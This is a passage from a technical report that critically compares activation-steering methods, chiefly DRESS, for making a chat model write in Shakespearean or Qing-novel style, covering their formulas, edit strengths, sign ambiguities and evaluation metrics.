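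PCA does not determine which end of its direction is Shakespearean, since $v$ and $-v$ fit the data equally well. With the wrong sign, the edit would make the model's writing less Shakespearean. Zou and colleagues use labels to choose the sign, so their method needs a little supervision, although they describe it as unsupervised.

The alternating signs matter when interpreting later comparisons. Im and Li compared representation engineering with the mean of differences on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They applied both methods at the same layer and tuned the strength of each separately. The task was to make the model choose multiple-choice answers that showed a given behaviour, such as refusal. The mean of differences did better on all seven behaviours, by 6 to 48 percentage points. For one behaviour, they plotted the activations and found that the two kinds of answer differed in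 a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector, as in the toy example. But their formula for representation engineering omits the alternating signs, so the poor results may reflect that omission as much as the method itself. Ma and colleagues' description of the baseline does not mention the signs either, which raises the same doubt about the baseline's style scores.

There are better reasons to prefer the mean. Im and Li prove that it is the constant vector that minimises

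$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v \rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between a shifted plain activation and its stylised partner. This guarantees closeness in activation space, not good text. The mean also has a natural length, since a strength of 1 covers the average gap between the two styles, while a principal component has length one and leaves the size of the edit entirely to the researcher.

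Zou and colleagues found similar results when they compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression classified scenarios best, but adding its direction barely changed the model's output. PCA did well overall, and the difference of class means did best. They also warn that with few examples, the first principal component sometimes captures a superficial feature the examples share.

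### Applying the vector

Zou and colleagues describe three ways of combining a vector $v$ with an activation $R$. The last column shows the result when $v = (1, 0)$ and $R = (-2, 1)$, an activation on the plain side of a style direction.

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | $R + v$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| Piece-wise | $R + \mathrm{sign}(R^{\top}v)\,v$ | $(-3, 1)$ |
| Projection | $R - \dfrac{R^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$ | $(0, 1)$ |

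Linear combination moves the activation towards the target style, or away from it if the sign is negative. The piece-wise operation pushes the activation further towards the side it is already on, which here is the plain one. Projection removes the style component. Only linear combination reliably adds a style, and the other methods in this report use it.

The vector can also take different forms. The reading vector is the same for every input. To get a contrast vector, the researcher runs each input through the model with two opposing instructions and takes the difference between the activations. A third option, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains small additional matrices on the attention weights so that the model's activations approximate the edited ones. The researcher can then merge these matrices into the model's weights, so they add no computation when the model runs.

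On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the unedited 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model scored 31.0%. The reading vector raised this to 34.1%, LoRRA to 42.3% and the contrast vector to 47.9%. The contrast vector more than triples the computation needed to generate an answer. That may be worthwhile for truthfulness, because telling the model to be truthful had not helped. It is harder to justify for style when the model already follows an instruction to write like Shakespeare. Ma and colleagues' baseline uses a fixed principal component, as does the reading vector, which gained the least here.

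The choice of layers is empirical. For contrast vectors in the 7-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues edited every third layer from 8 to 29, with a strength of 0.25. They chose the settings that made truthful answers most probable on a small set of model-generated examples. For LoRRA, they kept to layers 10 to 18 because later layers were unstable. When reading truthfulness, they used a few labelled examples to pick the best layer. Even LoRRA, which modifies attention weights, treats all the heads in a layer alike.

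### What editing a whole layer gains and risks

Editing a whole layer is simpler than editing individual heads. ITI requires probing every head and choosing how many to edit, whereas mean-centring requires only two averages per layer and a choice of layer and strength. Mean-centring can also shift the residual stream in any direction, which an edit to a single head cannot do.

That freedom makes the quality of the vector more important. Izawa and colleagues argued that a vector measured in the stream can pick up unrelated information, and neither method filters it out. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) connect this danger to superposition, where features overlap, so changing one can alter others and make the model less capable or coherent. They add that simultaneous edits may reinforce or cancel each other.

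Editing consecutive layers makes this worse because the additions accumulate in the stream. If six layers each add a similar vector, the stream after the sixth contains roughly six times the single-layer edit, plus the intervening layers' responses to the edits. Zou and colleagues address this for contrast vectors by editing the earliest layer first and recalculating the vector for each later one. Fixed vectors, like those in the style baselines, do not account for earlier edits.

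Recent measurements confirm that side effects are common. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, applying all single-layer edits to the residual stream at layer 20. They measured how clearly the text expressed a target concept and how fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety changed. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Methods that trained their edits tended to achieve a better trade-off than methods that calculated a direction directly from activations, such as the difference of means, PCA and LAT.

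LAT and PCA also scored poorly on *AxBench* (2025), even with the best strength chosen separately for each concept. On its scale from 0 to 2, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, LAT averaged 0.127 and PCA 0.105 on Gemma 2 models. The concepts in both benchmarks are mostly topics and other text features, not literary styles, and neither benchmark compares whole-layer edits with edits to selected heads using the same vectors. The results show that whole-layer edits can be ineffective or have harmful side effects, but not that editing selected heads would fix these problems.

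## How does DRESS confine the edit to a style subspace?

DRESS (Disentangling Representation Editing in Style Subspace) edits selected attention heads, as ITI does. It changes each selected head's output only along a few directions that Ma and colleagues take to carry style. These directions span the head's style subspace. DRESS trains only the probes that rank the heads. The rest of the method requires one matrix decomposition per head and some averages over the contrast pairs.

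### Finding the subspace

Ma and colleagues use about 4,000 contrast pairs for Shakespeare's style, about half of them from the plays. The rest come from everyday questions, since the questions in the plays are in Elizabethan English and unlike what users ask. The researchers rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the top 64.

At each of these heads they take the difference $\delta_n$ for every pair $n$ and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix $D$. With $N$ pairs and head outputs of $d$ numbers, $D$ has $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites it as

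$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i\, r_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are directions in the head's output space, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The singular value $s_i$ measures how far the differences extend along $v_i$ in total, and $r_i$ holds each pair's share. DRESS keeps the $K$ directions with the largest singular values. In the main experiments, $K = 16$. Each head output in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, the edited model, has 128 numbers, so DRESS keeps one eighth of the directions.

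Unlike standard PCA, this decomposition does not subtract the mean of the differences first. In the earlier example where centred PCA returned only noise, SVD returns the style direction $(1, 0)$ with a singular value of 6, compared with 2 for the noise.

### Setting the strength

DRESS gives each direction its own strength, made of two parts. The global strength is the average shift from plain to target style along that direction:

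$$\beta_i = \langle \bar\delta, v_i \rangle,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the mean of all the differences. The token-level factor compares the head's current output $o$ with $\mu^{+}$, its average output over the target-style answers:

$$\gamma_i = \cos(\mu^{+} - o,\; v_i) = \frac{\langle \mu^{+} - o,\, v_i\rangle}{\lVert \mu^{+} - o\rVert}.$$

At each token, DRESS then replaces $o$ with

$$o + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda\,(1+\gamma_i)\,\beta_i\, v_i,$$

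where $\lambda$ is the overall edit strength, 3 in the main experiments.

Suppose a head outputs three numbers and the kept directions are $v_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1,0)$. If $\bar\delta = (2, 1, 0.5)$, then $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. At one token, the gap $\mu^{+} - o$ is $(3, -4, 0)$, which has length 5, so $\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_2 = -0.8$. The edit adds $3 \times 1.6 \times 2 = 9.6$ to the first number and $3 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$ to the second. DRESS strengthens the edit along $v_1$ because the output is below the Shakespearean average in that direction, and weakens it along $v_2$ because the output is already above the average there.

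Because $\gamma_i$ is a cosine, $1+\gamma_i$ lies between 0 and 2, so it can cancel or double the edit along a direction but never reverse it. It also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the output and the target average. A gap of $(0.03, -0.04, 0)$ gives the same $\gamma_i$ as $(3, -4, 0)$, so the edit does not shrink as the gap closes.

The adjustment will usually be smaller than in this example. The squares of all 128 $\gamma_i$ add up to 1, so if the gap is spread evenly across the directions, each $\gamma_i$ is about 0.09 in size. The adjustment will be larger if the gap lies mostly in the style subspace.

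Ma and colleagues record $\mu^{+}$ at the last token of finished answers, whereas $o$ usually comes from the middle of an unfinished one. Part of the gap between $\mu^{+}$ and $o$ may therefore reflect position in the answer instead of style. Truth Forest uses random cuts to address this problem.

### The edit without the token-level factor

Setting every $\gamma_i$ to zero leaves

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \langle \bar\delta, v_i\rangle\, v_i = \lambda P\bar\delta, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i v_i^{\top}.$$

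The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the style subspace, keeping the part inside the subspace and removing the rest. Without $\gamma$, DRESS steers selected heads with the difference of means, minus the part outside the top 16 directions. In the example, the edit is $(6, 3, 0)$, whereas steering with the whole mean difference would add $(6, 3, 1.5)$.

In this simplified version, the 16 directions collapse into one fixed vector per head, so the subspace is no more expressive than a single steering vector, although Ma and colleagues present it as more expressive. Only $\gamma$ lets the edit change direction from token to token, and the bound on the squares limits the edit's departure from $\lambda P\bar\delta$ to a length of at most $\lambda$ times the largest $|\beta_i|$. If one direction accounts for most of the shift, the token-level factor mainly changes the edit's length.

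The subspace can include irrelevant directions along which the differences vary widely but average to zero. If $v_i$ is such a direction, then $\beta_i = 0$ and the edit does nothing along it, whatever the value of $\gamma_i$.

### Why a bias cannot store the full edit

The vector $\lambda P\bar\delta$ is constant, so a researcher can store its effect as a bias, as with ITI. The remainder of the edit,

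$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \gamma_i\, \beta_i\, v_i,$$

depends on $o$, which differs at every token, and a bias adds the same numbers every time. Changing the model's weights would not help either. A weight matrix can only apply a linear function to $o$, and dividing by $\lVert \mu^{+} - o\rVert$ makes $\gamma_i$ non-linear.

Computing the factors and adding up the directions takes little extra arithmetic, about 260,000 multiplications per token across 64 heads in a model with about 14 billion weights. The step is inconvenient because standard programs for running language models do not include it. According to *DRESS LLM*, the README for Ma and colleagues' code, the user saves an edited model and then generates answers with a separate script that adapts the strength as it runs.

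### The sign of a singular vector

Like PCA, SVD does not determine the sign of each $v_i$. *SVD-ViT* (2026), a study of image models, explains that flipping $v_i$ and $r_i$ together leaves the decomposition unchanged, and that the resulting sign can depend on the software and even on rounding errors.

Without $\gamma$ this makes no difference. Replacing $v_i$ with $-v_i$ also changes the sign of $\beta_i$, so the product $\beta_i v_i$ stays the same. But $\gamma_i$ changes sign too, and the edit along that direction goes from

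$$\lambda(1+\gamma_i)\,\beta_i v_i \quad\text{to}\quad \lambda(1-\gamma_i)\,\beta_i v_i.$$

In the example, flipping $v_2$ gives $\beta_2 = -1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.8$. The edit to the second number rises from 0.6 to 5.4, even though the data are the same and the decomposition is equally valid. The larger edit is also wrong, because the output had already passed the Shakespearean average along that direction and the edit pushes it much further.

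The formula works as intended only when $v_i$ points from plain to target style, so that $\beta_i$ is positive. Ma and colleagues give no rule to ensure this in the formulas, the step-by-step algorithm or the README, though their scripts may apply one. They report better scores with $\gamma$ than without it, which could mean that the code fixes the signs or that reversed factors do little damage. With a $\gamma_i$ of 0.09, a reversed factor would be 0.91 instead of 1.09.

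One line of code can fix this by flipping $v_i$ whenever $\beta_i$ is negative. *EasySteer* does the equivalent for PCA vectors, reversing a vector if the negative examples have a higher average projection onto it than the positive ones. Anyone reimplementing DRESS from the paper would need to add such a rule, because without it two machines could produce different text from the same pairs.

A later method avoids the problem altogether. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *StyliTruth*, find directions with the same SVD but set the strength in proportion to

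$$s_i\,\langle \mu^{+} - o,\, v_i\rangle.$$

The product of this term and $v_i$ contains the singular vector twice, so flipping the vector's sign doesn't change the result. Because DRESS doesn't divide by the length of the gap between the output and the target average, the push weakens as the output nears that average, and it reverses if the output goes past.

### Large differences and stylistic ones

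DRESS assumes that the directions along which paired answers differ most are the stylistic ones. For any singular direction, the average squared difference splits into two parts:

$$\frac{s_i^2}{N} = \mathrm{Var}_i + \beta_i^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of the differences along $v_i$. A direction can therefore rank highly because the two styles differ consistently along it, or because individual pairs differ a lot in no consistent way.

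If four differences are $(1, 3)$, $(1, 3)$, $(1, -3)$ and $(1, -3)$, every pair shows the same shift of 1 in the first number, and the second is noise. SVD ranks the noise first because it is larger. With $K = 1$, DRESS would keep only the direction $(0, 1)$, find that $\beta_1 = 0$ and make no edit. With $K = 2$, it would recover the full shift. Keeping 16 directions makes a total failure unlikely, but DRESS can still drop a small, consistent feature of style if large, erratic differences rank above it.

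The projection also does not filter out consistent differences in meaning between the paired answers, because SVD keeps any large, consistent difference. One training pair answers a question about the technology that powered some cities. The plain answer says that the verse "does not specifically mention" the technology, while GPT-4's Shakespearean version says that it does not denote "the kind of magick". If GPT-4 regularly replaced modern things with archaic ones, that change of content would be part of $\bar\delta$ and probably of the subspace too.

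Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, also project a mean shift onto a subspace, but they choose the subspace differently. For a target concept $t$, they take the leading eigenvectors of

$$S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal N} S_c,$$

where $S_c$ measures how far the activations for concept $c$ spread around a common centre, $\mathcal N$ is the set of other concepts, and $r$ sets the penalty for spread that those concepts share. With $r = 0$ the method keeps the directions of greatest spread in the target's own activations, which resembles DRESS's criterion. A positive $r$ demotes directions along which everything varies.

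To test this, they deliberately confounded concept with topic. For ten concepts from AxBench, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. Steering with the unprojected shift scored 0.306 on this skewed data, down from 0.565 with balanced topics, and the shift had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. The contrastive projection scored 0.543 on the skewed data, with a cosine similarity of 0.071. Removing the topic direction by hand scored 0.583, but this requires topic labels.

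These edits were to the residual stream, and the concepts were not literary styles. The two answers in each DRESS pair also respond to the same question, which keeps the topic roughly constant. The experiment still shows that projection can remove a confound when other classes can be used to identify irrelevant variation. DRESS has only the plain and stylised versions of the same answers, with no such classes. Other old-fashioned registers might fill that role, since variation they shared with Shakespeare would be less likely to be specific to him.

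It is hard to tell from the published experiments whether DRESS's own projection helps. Ma and colleagues vary the edit strength and the number of heads but report no results for different values of $K$. They also don't compare $P\bar\delta$ with the whole of $\bar\delta$ at the same heads and strength, a comparison that would isolate the subspace's contribution.

### Is style at right angles to meaning?

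An edit within the style subspace preserves meaning only if the directions that carry meaning lie outside it. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that they do, because activations in a very large model are approximately orthogonal with high probability, so different functions of language are likely to occupy separate subspaces.

The DRESS paper cites two works for this, but neither establishes it for attention heads. *Overparameterized random feature regression with nearly orthogonal data* (2022) studies a simplified kind of network and assumes nearly orthogonal data. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) studies models that handle images and text. It finds that separate directions in weight space govern different tasks, whereas DRESS edits activations.

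The conclusion would not follow even if the directions in a head were random. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.09. But a 16-dimensional subspace contains, on average, one eighth of a random direction's squared length, or about 35% of its length. Directions in a trained model are also not random. Shen and colleagues found that style and truthfulness overlap more in heads that respond to both than in other heads.

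Nothing in the algorithm enforces the separation between style and meaning. SVD makes the kept directions orthogonal to one another, but not to a direction for meaning, because its input doesn't identify one. Orthogonality would not guarantee independent behaviour anyway, as Xenos and colleagues note, citing other recent work. The later layers are non-linear, so two orthogonal edits in one head can still interact there.

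One of the published answers suggests that content changes along with style. A user gives his name and age and asks what medical questions the model would like to ask. The unedited model replies that it lacks the authority to ask any and offers general information. Under DRESS, it asks whether his blood is "hot or cold" and whether his lungs are "stopp'd with phlegm". The edited answer uses the period's medical ideas as well as its vocabulary, and it asks the questions that the unedited model declined to ask. A single answer cannot show whether the subspace or some later interaction caused the change.

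### The density plots

To check that the subspace carries style, Ma and colleagues picked one edited head at random and projected its outputs for plain and target-style answers onto $v_1$ and $v_2$, the two leading directions. They plotted a smoothed density of the projections for each style, then did the same with $v_{K+1}$ and $v_{K+2}$, the first two directions that DRESS discards. The styles formed clearly different distributions along the leading directions and nearly identical ones along the discarded directions. They conclude that DRESS "successfully isolates style from semantics".

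The plots show that the two kinds of answer separate along the leading directions of that head. The contrast with the discarded directions is partly a result of how SVD orders them. The distance between the two averages along $v_i$ is $|\beta_i|$, which by the formula for $s_i^2/N$ can be no more than $s_i/\sqrt{N}$. SVD sorts the directions from largest $s_i$ to smallest, so this limit is lower for the later ones. The plots could have looked much the same if the stylised answers had differed from the plain ones only in length.

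The plots label points only by style, so they do not show meaning. Answers in the same style differ mainly in content, so if they are widely scattered along $v_1$, that direction probably reflects content too. Colouring the points by subject would help show whether it does.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses two stricter tests on subspaces for other behaviours. It measures the overlap between subspaces by their principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. It also tests whether a subspace matters by intervening on it with held-out examples, rather than assuming it matters because it captures variance. For DRESS, a researcher could build a second subspace from answers that share a style but differ in meaning, and compare it with the style subspace. The average squared cosine of the principal angles would be 0 for subspaces at right angles, 1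 for identical ones, and about 0.125 for two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a head's output space. The researcher could then remove the style subspace from the head outputs while the model writes in Shakespeare's style, and check whether "thou" and "doth" disappear while the content of the answer stays the same.

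## How do the methods' heads, layers and edit strengths compare?

Ma and colleagues tested five editing methods on the same chat model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The table gives each method's settings for style. The last column comes from the method's formula.

| Method | Where it edits | Directions | Edit strength | What the strength multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 64 heads | one per head | 3 | the standard deviation of the head's outputs along the direction |
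| Truth Forest | 48 heads | several, merged into one per head | 40 | the same standard deviation, times a weighted sum of probe directions |
| DRESS | 64 heads | 16 per head | 3 | the mean difference along each direction, times a token-level factor between 0 and 2 |
| Mean-centring (paired version) | layers 17–22 | one per layer | 3 | the mean difference in the residual stream |
| Representation engineering | layers 15–25 | one per layer | 4 | a principal component of length one |

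Three of the methods have an edit strength of 3, but a strength of 3 is a different size of edit in each.

### How much of the model each method edits

The base model has 40 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,600 heads in total, according to the configuration file from Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it. ITI and DRESS each edit 64 of these heads (4%), and Truth Forest edits 48 (3%).

ITI and DRESS both rank heads by probe accuracy at the last token of the answer. If they also used the same data split, they edited the same 64 heads, and any difference in their scores comes from the vectors and strengths. Truth Forest's 48 heads should mostly be the top 48 in the same ranking if its outputs were also recorded at the last token. However, the random cuts in its original version change the ranking a great deal, and Ma and colleagues don't mention whether they used them.

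Mean-centring edits six of the 40 layers and representation engineering edits eleven, all near the middle of the network. These counts aren't directly comparable with the head counts, because an edit to the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions and an edit to one head has only 128. ITI's vectors contain 8,192 numbers in total, mean-centring's 30,720 and representation engineering's 56,320. DRESS stores about 140,000, because each head needs 16 directions, their strengths and an average output to compare against. All of these totals are very small compared with the model's 14 billion weights.

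Ma and colleagues chose the settings by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They give one set of values per method, apparently for both Shakespeare and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, though a strength that suits one style may be wrong for the other. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate questions for tuning, so they may have tuned on the test questions. That would inflate every method's scores, probably most for methods with more settings to adjust. DRESS has three: the number of heads, the number of directions and the strength.

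### Why the strengths are not comparable

ITI counts in standard deviations, while DRESS and mean-centring count in mean differences. How the two units relate depends on the head. Let the mean difference at a head have length $\Delta$, and let each style's outputs have standard deviation $s$ along it. Li and colleagues compute ITI's $\sigma$ from both classes together, so with equal numbers of plain and stylised answers

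$$\sigma^2 = s^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{4}.$$

So $\sigma$ is always at least half of $\Delta$. At strength 3, ITI moves the output by at least $1.5\Delta$ if it uses the mean difference as its direction, whereas steering with the mean difference itself moves it by exactly $3\Delta$. ITI makes the smaller edit whenever $\Delta$ is more than about $1.15s$. If both styles' outputs follow bell curves, a simple cut-off along the direction would classify about 72% of answers correctly at that threshold. Heads chosen for accurate style probes may well have a larger $\Delta$ than this.

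The choice of unit also affects how the edit's size varies across heads. If two heads both have a mean difference of 2, but $s = 1$ at the first and $s = 3$ at the second, then at strength 3 the mean-difference edit is 6 at both, while ITI's is 4.2 at the first and 9.5 at the second. ITI's edit is largest at the heads whose outputs vary most, while DRESS's is largest where the two styles' average outputs differ most, so no single ITI strength can match DRESS at every head.

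Truth Forest's strength of 40 looks enormous, but its size depends on a detail of the implementation. Chen and colleagues call the merged direction a "unit axis", meaning that it has length one. With the decaying weights in their formula, though, the sum of three perpendicular directions of length one has a length of only

$$\sqrt{e^{-2} + e^{-4} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.40.$$

With that sum, a strength of 40 moves the head's output by about 16 standard deviations, or by 40 if the code rescales the sum to length one.

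The two methods' strengths also changed in opposite directions when the task changed from truthfulness to style. ITI's fell from the 15 that Li and colleagues settled on to 3, while Truth Forest's rose from the 10 that Chen and colleagues used for its main version to 40. Both strengths multiply a standard deviation, so a difference between the tasks would more likely move them the same way. The baselines may use different kinds of direction, or vectors of different lengths.

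Which of the two whole-layer methods makes the larger edit depends on the length of the mean difference, which Ma and colleagues don't report. If the length at some layer were 20, mean-centring at strength 3 would add a vector of length 60, and representation engineering at strength 4 would add one of length 4. If the length were 1, representation engineering would make the larger edit. If the vectors were similar across the chosen layers, their sum would be about 18 mean differences for mean-centring and up to 44 units of length for representation engineering.

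In StyliTruth, Shen and colleagues edit the same chat model but measure edit strength in yet another unit, the singular value, which grows with the square root of the number of contrast pairs. If the code follows the formula, 4,000 pairs would give an edit ten times as large as 40 similar pairs at the same strength. DRESS avoids this dependence on the number of pairs because its $\beta_i$ is an average. Shen and colleagues got their best results with 64 directions per head, four times as many as DRESS uses.

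An edit strength doesn't carry over reliably between setups, even within one method. Li and colleagues tuned ITI separately for several kinds of direction and found that the best strength was 15 for probe weights, 20 for the difference of means and 5 for directions from contrast-consistent search, a method that needs almost no labels. The best strength also fell from 20 to 5 when they edited every head instead of a selection. For mean-centring, Jorgensen and colleagues used strengths as different as 60 and 3 in different models and layers.

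### A worked example

Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and a researcher has recorded it on four contrast pairs.

| Pair | Plain answer | Shakespearean answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (4, −3) | (2, −3) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 4 | (2, 0) | (4, −2) | (2, −2) |

In every pair, Shakespearean English raises the first number by 2. The changes in the second number average to zero, so the mean difference is $\bar\delta = (2, 0)$. Steering with this vector at strength 3 adds $(6, 0)$.

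ITI uses the same direction and multiplies it by the strength and the standard deviation of the eight first numbers. These numbers are 0, 2, 0 and 2 for the plain answers and 2, 4, 2 and 4 for the Shakespearean ones. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so at strength 3 ITI adds about $(4.24, 0)$.

DRESS starts with the singular value decomposition of the differences. The squared differences sum to $4 \times 2^2 = 16$ in the first number and $9 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 26$ in the second, and the cross terms cancel. The top singular direction is therefore $(0, 1)$, with singular value $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$, and the second is $(1, 0)$, with singular value 4. The mean difference has no component along $(0, 1)$, so $\beta_1 = 0$, and its component along $(1, 0)$ gives $\beta_2 = 2$. Without the token-level factor $\gamma$, DRESS adds nothing if it keeps only the top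 direction and $(6, 0)$ if it keeps both.

The full method also needs the head's current output, say $o = (1, 1)$. The average Shakespearean output is $\mu^{+} = (3, 0)$, so the gap is $(2, -1)$, with length $\sqrt{5}$. If the second direction points towards the target style, as $v_2 = (1, 0)$, then

$$\gamma_2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.894, \qquad 3 \times (1 + 0.894) \times 2 \approx 11.4.$$

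DRESS adds $(11.4, 0)$. If the software happens to return $v_2 = (-1, 0)$ and nothing corrects the sign, $\gamma_2$ becomes $-0.894$ and the edit shrinks to $(0.63, 0)$.

| Edit at strength 3 | Added to the head output |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | (6, 0) |
| ITI, along the mean difference | (4.24, 0) |
| DRESS without $\gamma$, one direction | (0, 0) |
| DRESS without $\gamma$, two directions | (6, 0) |
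| Full DRESS, two directions, $v_2 = (1, 0)$ | (11.4, 0) |
| Full DRESS, two directions, $v_2 = (-1, 0)$ | (0.63, 0) |

### Choosing directions

With one direction, DRESS misses the consistent shift, for the reason given in the previous section. It adds either none of the shift or all of it, depending on which direction ranks first. If the second numbers in pairs 1 and 2 were ±1 instead of ±3, their squares would total 10 instead of 26, $(1, 0)$ would rank first, and DRESS would add the full $(6, 0)$.

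With standard PCA, representation engineering misses the shift and adds noise. Its direction is also $(0, 1)$, and because it adds a vector of fixed length, the edit at strength 4 is $(0, 4)$ or $(0, -4)$, which is all noise. The original method reverses every other difference, which happens to give $(1, 0)$ for the pairs in the order shown, but gives $(0, 1)$ if pairs 2 and 3 swap places. With many such pairs in random order, it would converge to $(0, 1)$, because the erratic changes are larger than the consistent one.

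ITI's result depends on which direction the baseline uses. Li and colleagues use the difference of means by default. Ma and colleagues don't specify a direction for their baseline, but they describe ITI as building on a method that steers along a probe's weights. In the example, a probe that separates the two styles by the widest margin points along $(5, 2)$ and classifies all eight outputs correctly. No cut-off on the first number alone can do this, because both styles include an output whose first number is 2. An ITI edit in the probe's direction would be about $(3.2, 1.3)$, so it would also shift the second number.

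### Choosing a strength

The first number has to rise by 2 to reach the Shakespearean average of 3. The mean-difference edit takes it to 7, ITI to 5.2 and full DRESS to 12.4, all beyond the recorded answers, none of which goes above 4. Oddly, the edit with the wrong sign comes closest to the average. A strength of 3 evidently isn't meant to place each head at its typical Shakespearean output. Because 96% of heads are unedited, the edit may need to push each remaining head past its average to change the text noticeably.

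Tuning the strengths removes much of the apparent difference between the methods' edits. Raising ITI's strength to 4.24 gives $(6, 0)$, the same edit as the mean difference and two-direction DRESS without $\gamma$. Full DRESS also gives this edit when $\lambda$ is lowered to about 1.58, but only if the current output is $(1, 1)$. So for a single head, a grid search could make several of these methods produce nearly the same edit. In the real model, they differ because one strength setting has to work for every chosen head, and because DRESS's strength changes from token to token.

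The example can't show which method will score best on a benchmark. Using only two dimensions exaggerates the token-level factor. With a $\gamma$ of 0.09, which is typical for a head with 128 dimensions, full DRESS would add 6.5 instead of 11.4. Keeping one direction out of two is also a much harsher test than keeping 16 out of 128. A larger edit to one head doesn't necessarily produce more Shakespearean text once the rest of the network has processed it.

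Researchers could compare the methods more fairly by adjusting each one until the same share of its answers passed as Shakespearean, then measuring how much of the unedited responses' meaning survived.

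## How are style, meaning and fluency measured?

To compare steering methods, Ma and colleagues built two benchmarks, one from Shakespeare's plays in English and one from *Dream of the Red Chamber* in Chinese. They score the answers automatically for style, meaning and fluency, and GPT-4 gives each answer an overall rating. They report no human ratings, so their comparison depends on how well these measures work.

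### The two benchmarks

Ma and colleagues built the Shakespeare benchmark from exchanges between two characters, treating the first speech as a question and the reply as its answer, though many of the first speeches are not questions. In *Macbeth*, for example, Malcolm says "Dispute it like a man", and Macduff answers "I shall do so: But I must also feele it as a man". The Chinese benchmark uses dialogue from the novel and from film and television adaptations, so modern screenwriters probably wrote some of its target-style answers.

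When GPT-4 rewrote these replies in modern language, each prompt contained only the reply, not the speech before it. That probably explains why GPT-4 missed Kent's joke about Oswald being out of breath.

The everyday questions and their plain answers come from MOSS, a general question-and-answer dataset. GPT-4 restyled the answers, using a few lines from the plays or the novel as a guide. For the Chinese answers, GPT-4 was told to use the novel's mix of classical and vernacular language, with attention to its Qing-dynasty slang.

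| | Shakespeare | *Dream of the Red Chamber* |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs from literature | 2,038 | 2,589 |
| Training pairs from everyday questions | 1,960 | 1,500 |
| All training pairs | 3,998 | 4,089 |
| Test questions from literature | 200 | 200 |
| Everyday test questions | 200 | 200 |

The paper gives the Shakespeare training total as 4,098, but its two parts add up to 3,998. GPT-4 wrote the target-style answer in 49% of the Shakespeare pairs and 37% of the Chinese pairs.

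During testing, the model sees only the question. It always picks the most probable next token, so a repeated question gets the same answer.

### How the scores work

Style intensity (SI) is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target style. Ma and colleagues trained the classifier, a version of the small language model BERT, to distinguish target-style answers from ordinary ones.

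Semantic preservation (SP) compares each steered answer with the unedited answer to the same question. An embedding model called BGE converts both texts into vectors meant to represent their meaning. SP is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over all pairs of answers.

The fluency score (FS) is based on perplexity, which measures how surprising the unedited model finds the steered answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

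$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right), \qquad \mathrm{FS} = \frac{1}{1+\log \mathrm{PPL}}.$$

The published fluency score is the average of the scores for each answer. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, an answer that scores 0.4 has $\log \mathrm{PPL} = 1/0.4 - 1 = 1.5$, so its perplexity is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. Such text is about as hard for the model to predict as random choices among 4.5 equally likely tokens.

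The overall assessment (OA) is the product of the three scores. For DRESS on the Shakespeare benchmark,

$$0.995 \times 0.733 \times 0.396 \approx 0.289.$$

The first number means that the classifier accepted 398 of the 400 answers as Shakespearean.

GPT-4 also rates each answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the style of the plays or novel and how well it responds to the question.

### How similar measures compare with human ratings

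*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested measures of the same kinds against human ratings of sentences rewritten to either reverse their sentiment or remove toxic language. The table gives the correlations for English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Measure | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|
| Style: trained classifier | 0.51 | 0.36 |
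| Style: GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Meaning: embedding similarity | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Meaning: GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Fluency: GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Fluency: GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Overall: conventional measures combined | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Overall: GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The combined score in the table is the geometric mean of one conventional measure for each quality. A geometric mean ranks answers in the same order as a product, so this is close to a test of OA's design, and the result is poor. However, the study covered sentiment and toxicity, which are very different from literary register, and it did not cover Chinese. The figures are a reason to doubt the DRESS scores, but they don't show how inaccurate those scores are.

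### Style intensity

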